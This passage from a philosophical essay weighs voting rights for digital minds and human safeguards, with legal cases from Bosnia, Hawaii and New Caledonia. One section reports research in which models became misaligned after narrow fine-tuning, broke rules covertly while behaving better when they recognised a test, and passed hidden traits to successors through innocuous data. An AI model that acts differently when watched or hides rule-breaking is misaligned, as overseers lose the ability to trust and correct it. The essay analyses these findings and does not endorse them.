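They also point out that the obvious default for a child's genes is to leave them to chance, whereas a programmer has to choose some goal for an AI and may as well choose a good one. However, developers could also choose not to create such minds. If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right that engineers would have to make AI systems into persons deliberately, a developer can't excuse choosing a person's values by saying that the person was going to exist anyway.

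Bradley and Saad raise a practical difficulty for Petersen's defence. Petersen's machine creates people who have the chosen desires from the start, but developers would have to train an emulation such as Emma over a long period, correcting wishes she already had. They could not get her consent to this training beforehand, because the training itself would make her willing to consent. If they also had to deceive her during safety tests, her consent could not be properly informed.

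Consent from a designed mind is therefore weak evidence that an arrangement is fair, especially if the mind could never have refused. Bostrom and Shulman don't rely on consent alone. They don't think it is generally wrong to give an AI particular motives, but they advise against making minds that would probably lead unhappy lives, even if those minds would be glad to exist. The terms have to be defensible without appeal to the mind's consent. A digital mind with a good life gives up little by leaving humans 0.01% of all resources. Agreeing to be switched off whenever humans found it inconvenient would be a far greater sacrifice, and designing the mind to agree would not make that arrangement fair.

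### Making the values last

Even a fair design would protect humans only if developers could instil the values reliably, check that they had done so and keep later training from undoing them. Recent experiments on language models give reasons to doubt that they could. In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. Employers would constantly retrain digital workers for new jobs, and training that seemed unrelated to politics might change how those workers voted.

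Training can also improve behaviour. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported teaching the model o3 to reason about explicit rules against deception. The share of tests in which it secretly broke rules fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also became more likely to recognise that it was in a test, which by itself made it behave better, so it might break rules more often in ordinary use. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and o3, and may keep their values better. Testers would still have to rule out that a mind supports human protections only while it thinks someone is checking. Bostrom and Shulman add that even if experts verified that an AI was trustworthy, they might struggle to convince the public.

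Exact copying would preserve a mind's values, along with any flaws that testers had missed. Training new generations is riskier than copying. In another 2025 experiment, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a language model prefer owls and had it write lists containing only numbers. A second model, built from the same starting point and trained on those lists, also came to prefer owls. Digital minds that trained their successors might pass on political attitudes in the same way, without inspectors seeing anything unusual in the training data. This could help opponents of human protections preserve their values as much as it helped supporters.

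Small losses of support for human protections would add up over generations. If 99% of each generation inherited its predecessors' support and nobody who lost it ever regained it, supporters would become a minority after 69 generations. That would take about a human lifetime if a new generation appeared every year, but less than six years if one appeared every month.

Competition could have the same effect without changing anyone's mind. Bostrom and Shulman warn that unregulated evolution would favour whatever reproduces fastest in the short run. If 99% of digital minds supported human protections and their number doubled every year, the other 1% would catch up in about 73 years by doubling every eleven months, or in less than seven years by doubling every six months. Supporters who limited their own copying for the sake of humans would fall behind in the same way, so they would need a law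 that limited everyone else too.

Digital minds might also edit their own goals, and a mind that has adopted a new goal may not want the old one back. Bostrom and Shulman suggest keeping saved earlier versions of a mind, which could approve or veto later changes. If these versions could veto every change of political opinion, digital minds would lose the freedom to reconsider that Schwitzgebel and Garza think they deserve. This safeguard would be less necessary if a large supermajority of digital voters supported human protections from the start. If 90% did, more than four in ten of those supporters could change their minds before supporters lost their majority.

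To maintain that supermajority, a state would have to control which minds anyone could create and what values those minds started with. A faction could use the same methods to create loyal voters. For example, a governing party that wrote the official standard for supporting human protections could make loyalty to itself part of the standard, then license only the minds that met it.

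## The objection that safeguards bring back a franchise restricted by kind

A state that licensed minds for their loyalty would be choosing its voters' opinions. Most other safeguards don't do this, but several give humans political power that equally able digital minds lack. Critics can object that this brings back a franchise restricted by kind, in which power depends on what sort of being a voter is.

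1. Beings with equal moral status who can take part in politics are entitled to equal political power.
2. Some digital minds would have the same moral status as humans and could take part in politics.
3. The safeguards give each human more power than each digital mind because of what they are.
4. Racial and sexual franchises wronged people by dividing power according to what they were.
5. Therefore the safeguards wrong digital minds in the same way.

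Premise 2 depends on who qualifies for a vote, and an emulation of a human voter has the strongest claim. Premise 3 is partly arithmetic. If humans hold 40 of 100 seats and there are ten digital voters for each human, one human vote carries as much weight as 6.7 digital votes. Democracies already tolerate larger inequalities. A Wyoming resident, for example, has about 67 times as much representation in the US Senate as a Californian. However, a Californian can escape that disadvantage by moving to Wyoming, and a digital mind has no comparable option because it cannot become a biological human.

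Premise 4 needs an explanation of what was wrong with the old franchises. One answer is that they excluded people by race and sex, which have nothing to do with a person's ability to judge political questions. Substrate, the material a mind runs on, is also irrelevant to that ability, but how easily a mind can be copied does affect how elections work. Another answer is that the old franchises let one group rule over another. On that view, a human veto over laws about farmland might be harmless, while one over laws against mistreating digital minds would repeat the old wrong.

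People have long used the fear of being outnumbered to justify unequal voting. In 1918 Britain gave most men the vote at 21 but women only at 30, largely because women would otherwise have been the majority. Parliament lowered the age for women to 21 in 1928. Women became about 53% of the electorate, and men kept their property and their rights.

Politicians have often used the word "swamped" about immigrants. Margaret Thatcher, then leader of the British opposition, said in 1978 that people feared being "rather swamped by people with a different culture". In 1996 Pauline Hanson told the Australian parliament that the country was "in danger of being swamped by Asians", when about one resident in twenty had been born in Asia. Defenders of white rule in South Africa similarly warned that Black voters would outnumber white ones. They were right, but that did not justify apartheid, because the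 people they excluded were most of the country's own population.

This history is a good reason to distrust the argument, but none of these groups could double in a year, and nobody could manufacture them to win an election. The objection is therefore strongest against safeguards that would apply even if the digital population grew slowly and nobody controlled its votes.

### Two principles and a test

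Shulman and Bostrom take two principles from earlier work by Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to these principles, two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in the substrate that implements them (the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination) or only in how they came into existence (the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination).

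The principles do not make every digital mind the equal of a human. Shulman and Bostrom point out that some digital minds would differ more from one another than a human differs from a cat. They also note possible exceptions to the principles. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren thought that relationships could raise a being's status, as they do for a pet. The philosopher Shelly Kagan gives a severely disabled human a higher status than an animal with similar faculties, because the human could easily have developed typical ones. Neither theory would lower an upload's status much, because an upload has human friends and a human past.

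Shulman and Bostrom test whether a rule is compatible with the principles by asking whether people would accept it for humans with the same powers as digital minds. If humans could duplicate themselves at will, they would probably change their constitutions to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most clones. Similar changes may therefore be acceptable for digital minds. The table applies this test to the main safeguards.

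| Safeguard | Would people accept it for humans who could clone themselves? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copies share one vote | Probably | It stops people from buying votes by making copies |
| Short wait before a copy can vote | Probably | It prevents copying just before an election |
| Limit on creating new minds | Probably | It restricts makers rather than existing citizens |
| Entrenched right to food or shelter | Yes, if everyone who needs them has it | Nobody gets extra votes |
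| Permanent chamber for people who cannot clone | Probably not | It also burdens people who never made a clone |
| Separate polities | Only with consent and fair terms | Some people would lose their home or citizenship |
| Designing voters' loyalties | Doubtful | Most people would reject it for their children |
| No vote for any clone | No | A clone can be as able as the original |

A rule triggered by rapid copying answers this objection best. Suppose anyone who makes more than two copies within four years has to share one vote with all of them. A human who used a cloning machine would face the same rule, and could avoid it by making fewer copies.

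A permanent human chamber is harder to defend. Suppose half of humanity gained the power to clone itself and the other half demanded a chamber of its own forever. Many people would support limits on cloning, but far fewer would agree that the cloners' descendants should always have weaker votes, even if those descendants had never cloned anyone.

The same distinction applies to Shulman and Bostrom's example of humans who make babies from garden debris. Limiting births would be easier to justify than giving the children already born a smaller vote when they grew up. The test supports limits on creating new voters more strongly than it supports unequal votes for people who already exist.

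However, a rule can be worded to pass the test and still be unfair. Mississippi's 1890 constitution disfranchised Black voters without mentioning race. A law that denied the vote to anyone whose mind "can be copied" would not mention digital minds either, but it would exclude even an upload who had never made a copy. A fair rule has to be based on what someone has done, or on a danger that the rule would reduce.

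The answer also depends on who takes the test, because people who could never clone themselves might accept very harsh rules for those who could. One remedy is to ask people what they would choose if they did not know whether they would be an original, a clone or somebody unable to copy themselves. This resembles Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that humans could take the standpoint of an artificial person, which might have no inner life. They suggest that an artificial person trained on a vast amount of human writing might understand the human standpoint much better than humans could understand its standpoint. The test is therefore most reliable for emulations, whose lives humans can at least begin to imagine.

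### An upload of a living voter

Suppose that Ruth, who is 50, has her brain scanned without injury, and an emulation of her starts running the next day. Both remember voting in the last election and want to vote in the next one. If the emulation is conscious in the same way as Ruth, they have equal moral status under the two principles.

If the biological Ruth and her upload have to share a vote, each has half. This treats them alike, though it would be unfair to Ruth if somebody had copied her without permission. A short waiting period gives Ruth a full vote and the upload none, but only for an election or two. The upload can reasonably accept this if it prevents other people from making copies just before polling day.

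If humans and digital minds elect separate chambers of equal power, the biological Ruth votes for the human chamber and her upload votes for the digital one. At r = 1,000, Ruth's vote has a thousand times the weight of her upload's, although the two would probably vote for the same things at first. If Ruth then died, her upload would still have the smaller vote for the rest of her own life, even though she might be the only surviving person who remembered Ruth's childhood.

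A defender of the human chamber could reply that the upload's interests have changed because she no longer needs food or clean air. That is true, but democracies do not usually give a person's vote less weight because her interests have changed. A farmer who sells her land and moves to a city can still vote for a party that promises to change farm policy.

The state could instead let the upload inherit Ruth's place on the human register when she dies. This would help the upload, but registration would then depend on ancestry. An engineered mind exactly like the upload would be excluded only because it wasn't copied from a human. The ontogeny principle would give the two minds the same moral status, so anyone defending the difference in treatment would need some other reason for it.

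### Equal status without equal votes

One reply to Premise 1 is that equal moral status does not require identical treatment. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of doctors who might offer a life-saving treatment to a younger patient over an older one of the same status, because the younger patient would benefit more. They also compare limits on an AI's freedom to reproduce with campaign finance laws, which limit how much speech billionaires can buy. Digital minds may need different rules on reproduction for the practical reason that they are easier to copy.

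Equal voting may be a rule suited to human conditions. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite the philosopher G. A. Cohen's argument that principles that depend on facts rest on deeper principles that do not. If the deeper principle behind equal voting is that nobody should dominate their fellow citizens, then giving each copy of a digital mind a vote could violate that principle by letting one mind outvote a country.

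This reply is convincing when someone makes a million copies to win an election. It is much weaker when applied to a thousand digital citizens with different makers, memories and opinions, because none of them dominates anyone. A practical reason for unequal treatment justifies it only in the cases where that reason applies. Votes also differ from medicine, because a patient who loses one treatment can still vote for a better health service, while citizens with weak votes have to rely on others to defend all their interests.

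Another version of the reply draws on Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey's argument in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. Humans would have far more at stake than digital minds in a law about farmland or air quality, so they could claim more power over it. But digital minds could claim more power over laws about electricity and the right to be backed up. If their stakes in other decisions were comparable to humans' and they were far more numerous, they would also have most of the power over those decisions.

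Somebody would have to measure these stakes, and people with power tend to overestimate their own. Defenders of property qualifications in nineteenth-century Britain said that owners should rule because they had a greater "stake in the country". The argument from stakes may justify a human veto over a short list of laws that threaten human survival, but it cannot justify one over all laws.

### Protecting a minority

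In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka defends special rights for minorities. He argues that a minority can be at an unfair disadvantage even when every citizen has the same rights, because the majority can outvote or outbid it on matters vital to its culture. For example, an indigenous people may lose its land to settlers who can pay more and soon outnumber it. Kymlicka defends land rights, self-government and guaranteed representation as "external protections", which shield a group from decisions by the larger society. He rejects most "internal restrictions", which let a group limit its own members' basic freedoms.

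Humans at r = 1,000 could make a similar case. They would be a small, vulnerable minority whose way of life the majority found expensive and might not understand. If some inequality in political power is fair when it protects an indigenous people's land, it could also be fair when it protects land that humans hold.

Kymlicka's conditions are stricter than this comparison suggests. He considers external protections fair only if they correct a real disadvantage, and he names apartheid as a case in which a minority used claims to such protection to dominate others. Before crossover, humans would usually be the majority and would probably own most of the land, chips and companies. An arrangement that protects humans once they are vulnerable might therefore give them an unfair privilege in the decades before.

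A human chamber could also impose an internal restriction. If people lost their human vote by uploading, the rule would punish them for leaving biological life, much as a church might punish members for changing their faith. Kymlicka's argument therefore gives stronger support to protecting people who need it than to using a register to police who remains human.

### Control over admission

Humans could also argue that an existing people may decide whether to share its government with newcomers. This argument does not require them to claim that digital minds are inferior. Shulman and Bostrom note that states spend far more on poor citizens than on foreigners who are poorer and just as deserving. Most people think that communities may favour their own members to some extent.

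Shulman and Bostrom reply that digital minds could become members of the community by working in it as administrators, advisers, factory workers or personal assistants. Many humans might have closer ties to these minds than to human strangers on the other side of the world. Favouring members over strangers would then be a reason to include many digital minds.

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a country could turn away most would-be immigrants, but he put a similar limit on this power. Once a country had admitted workers to live under its laws and do its jobs, it had to offer them a path to citizenship. He compared citizens who refused to do so to a family of tyrants living with servants.

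Walzer's limit is harder to satisfy with digital minds, because a company may create them inside the country. They never apply to enter, and they have no other country to return to. The best time for humans to use their right to control admission is before anyone creates such minds. A state could allow the creation of up to 100,000 new digital citizens a year, which would wrong nobody who already existed. However, an upload of an existing citizen would still have that citizen's claim to membership.

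### Insurance for an uncertain period

Humans could defend unequal power as a temporary precaution. When digital minds first appear, nobody may know which of them are conscious, how they will vote, or whether their makers can control them. Humans could find it impossible to take back the vote if they granted it by mistake, but they could correct a mistaken refusal within a few years. Bostrom and Shulman's advice against making permanent choices early seems to support waiting.

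Waiting would be less harmful if digital minds had other rights in the meantime. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests there is a case for rights to hold property, make contracts and sue humans for injuries. It also suggests a right to leave certain conditions permanently, so that nobody could restart a saved copy of a mind that had objected to being restarted. These rights would protect digital minds from some of the worst treatment without giving them control of the state.

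Humans would still have a strong incentive to extend the insurance. Colonial governments often told their subjects that they were not yet ready for self-government, and the same governments decided when they would be. If digital minds resented having no vote, humans could cite their hostility as a reason to keep denying them one. Bradley and Saad find the same circularity when a company cites competition to excuse its mistreatment of emulations, because companies that all acted on this excuse would create the competition they cited.

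A few years could also be a very long wait for a fast-thinking digital mind. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to make companies delete "obsolete" minds often and replace them with newer ones, so whole generations might be deleted before they could use the vote humans had promised them. A temporary restriction is therefore hard to defend unless the state also protects minds from deletion, or at least preserves them until the restriction ends.

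### Bosnia's excluded citizens

Courts have had to decide whether a settlement that protects some groups can exclude everyone else. The 1995 Dayton Agreement ended a war in Bosnia and Herzegovina by sharing power among three "constituent peoples", the Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. The upper chamber, the House of Peoples, has five members from each, and the presidency has one from each. Anyone who does not declare themselves Bosniak, Croat or Serb belongs to a category called "Others" and cannot hold any of these positions.

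In *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged this exclusion at the European Court of Human Rights. The court accepted that the rule had aimed to restore peace. The parties had agreed it during a fragile ceasefire, and all three peoples had to approve the settlement. But the judges found that keeping the rule was out of proportion to that aim. Bosnia had since unified its armed forces and taken steps towards joining the European Union, and legal advisers had described ways to share power without excluding everyone else.

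The judges did not require Bosnia to abandon power-sharing, and agreed that the country might not yet be ready for simple majority rule. One of the dissenters, Giovanni Bonello, thought they had underestimated the danger of renewed conflict. A digital citizen could use the judgment to argue that humans must show why their safeguard is still necessary, even if it was reasonable at first.

Bosnia did not change its constitution. In February 2026 the European Court of Human Rights upheld a complaint by Zlatan Begić, a member of parliament who belongs to the "Others" and could not stand for chair of the lower house (*Case of Begić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, 2026). According to the judgment, international mediators had accepted the ethnic privileges reluctantly and hoped Bosnia would phase them out. They gave the European Convention on Human Rights "priority over all other law", but Bosnia's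 Constitutional Court later held that this did not give it priority over the constitution itself. The House of Peoples must also approve constitutional amendments, so the groups that benefit can block reform.

The same day, in *Case of Begić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina (No. 2)* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights found discrimination in the rules for the presidency of the Federation, one of the country's two main regions. Bosnia's Constitutional Court had said in 2015 that excluding the "Others" was no longer the only way to keep the peace, but nearly ten years later nobody had amended the rules.

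Challenges to the power-sharing system as a whole have been less successful. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2023), a voter complained that the rules stopped him from supporting the candidates he preferred. His complaint mainly concerned the right to vote, while Sejdić and Finci's had concerned the right to stand (Strasbourg Observers, 2025). A panel of judges ruled for him, finding that the constituent peoples held a privileged position and were not an endangered minority. In June 2025 the court's Grand Chamber rejected the case because he had abused the right to apply to the court and had not shown that he was a victim (European Court of Human Rights, *Publication of the complete text of the judgment concerning Bosnia and Herzegovina*, 2025).

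Begić also challenged a veto that lets representatives of one region block laws that most members support. The European Court of Human Rights dismissed this complaint in *Begić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026), partly because he had not shown how the veto affected him personally. It added that the Convention does not guarantee all voters equal influence. N1's *ECHR issues four rulings on BiH* (2026) reports that a challenge to the role of the House of Peoples failed at the same time.

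If judges treated substrate like ethnicity, they would probably strike down a rule barring digital minds from a powerful office, but they might allow chambers with unequal voting weights. The Convention's ban on discrimination covers "birth or other status", so judges could apply it to digital minds without a new treaty, though they would first have to accept that digital minds have rights under the Convention. Someone with a partly digital brain who belonged to neither official group could already make an argument very close to Sejdić and Finci's.

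### Hawaii's ancestry rule

American law is stricter about dividing voters by ancestry. In 1978 Hawaii created an Office of Hawaiian Affairs to manage public money and programmes for its indigenous people. Only descendants of people living on the islands in 1778 could elect its trustees. Harold Rice, a rancher born in Hawaii, could not vote for them because his ancestors had arrived later.

In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), the US Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Rice. The Fifteenth Amendment bars states from denying citizens the vote because of race, and the majority held that Hawaii was using ancestry as a proxy for race. Hawaii argued that it was only letting the people who benefited from the programmes choose who ran them. The justices replied that a state could not assume one race was better qualified than another to vote on particular subjects.

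A council elected only by humans to control laws about land and food would face the same objection. So would a register of everyone born human, since it would also depend on ancestry. The Fifteenth Amendment might not prohibit either, because a mind's substrate is not race in the ordinary sense. But it also forbids states to deny the vote because of a "previous condition of servitude", and a digital citizen once owned by a company might rely on those words.

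Hawaii compared its rule to the special status of Native American tribes, which govern themselves and choose their own members. The Court's majority answered that the trustees were state officials chosen in state elections. By that reasoning, a human people running its own government would be in a stronger legal position than a state that reserved some of its elections for humans.

### New Caledonia's closed electorate

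In New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, a government did try to outnumber people with new voters. The indigenous Kanak make up about 41% of the population. In 1972 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, recommended large-scale immigration by French citizens, expecting Kanak nationalism to fail if other communities formed a majority. After violence in the 1980s killed dozens of people, the Nouméa Accord of 1998 restricted who could vote in provincial elections, which also decide who sits in the territory's Congress.

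A French academic who had moved to New Caledonia in 1995 challenged the rule that he could not vote in these elections until he had lived there for ten years. In *Py v. France* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the rule. Ten years was long, but the judges accepted it because New Caledonia was in transition, might become independent and had recently suffered serious violence. The academic could still vote in French national elections, whereas a digital mind barred from voting in the only country it had known would have no other national elections to vote in.

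In 2007, France made the restriction much stricter with a constitutional amendment that froze the provincial electorate, so that people who arrived after November 1998 could never qualify, however long they stayed. The share of registered voters who could not vote in provincial elections rose from about 7.5% in 1999 to about 19% in 2023. Voters rejected independence in three referendums between 2018 and 2021, although pro-independence parties boycotted the last.

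In May 2024 the French National Assembly approved an amendment to admit people with ten years' residence to the electorate, adding about 25,000 voters. Many Kanaks feared that these voters would end their chance of independence. Riots and their aftermath killed 14 people and caused more than €2 billion in damage, and the government dropped the amendment. An agreement reached in July 2025 would have admitted more long-term residents, but the main independence alliance rejected it the following month. At the start of 2026, the frozen electorate was still in the constitution, and France had postponed the provincial elections three times, most recently until June 2026 at the latest.

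Kanaks have a stronger case for special protection than humans would have at first, because a colonial power took their land and encouraged others to outnumber them. Humans would create the new population themselves and profit from its work. Their position would become more like the Kanaks' if a few companies or governments made digital voters against most people's wishes. New Caledonia also shows the danger of leaving the end of a restriction undecided, because newcomers came to see the closed list as unjust after many Kanaks had come to depend on it.

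### What makes a safeguard more defensible

A safeguard is easier to defend if it is triggered by something a person or company has done, such as making many copies in a short time, because everyone then has a way to avoid it. A rule that takes effect when the total number of digital voters reaches a certain level also burdens minds that did not cause the increase. If that increase is dangerous, the state should first restrict whoever is creating new minds, and reduce existing citizens' votes only if this fails.

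The scope of a safeguard should match the danger it addresses. Humans could reasonably ask for a veto over laws that would leave them without food, water or breathable air, and extend the same protection to any other being that needs these things. They would have much less reason to ask for a veto over rules on deleting digital minds. A protection based on needs would also continue to cover people whose needs changed. Ruth would keep her claim to food for as long as she had a body, and her upload would have a similar claim to electricity.

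Duration matters because the people who benefit from a safeguard usually have a say in ending it. A fixed end date is safer than a general promise of reform, and it is safer still if the safeguard lapses unless both humans and digital minds vote to renew it. Some protections may have to last longer because the danger they address lasts longer. A permanent right to food is easier to justify than a permanent chamber, since people will still need food after the two populations learn to trust each other. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AIs may deserve compensation, after the danger has passed, for restrictions that protect the public. If a state saved copies of early minds, it could compensate them even if it had stopped running them.

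Digital minds should have a say in rules that burden them, but many of them will not exist when humans write the first rules. A state could begin with a small number of digital citizens, including emulations, and require their separate agreement to any long-term safeguard. Bales and Gabriel (2026), in *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, recommend ongoing public deliberation when people disagree about whether AI systems are conscious. They think people might agree on policies without settling that question, or reach compromises that give every party something. They also admit that deliberation is slow, which is a serious drawback if the digital population is doubling every year.

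Digital minds' agreement to a weaker vote would also not be enough if their consent had been engineered. Bradley and Saad argue that stronger evidence of consent is needed when a harmful treatment mainly benefits someone else, as when a person donates a kidney to a stranger. Accepting a weaker vote to protect humans is such a sacrifice. Digital citizens would need independent advice, time to consider the terms and the freedom to refuse without losing the computers they run on.
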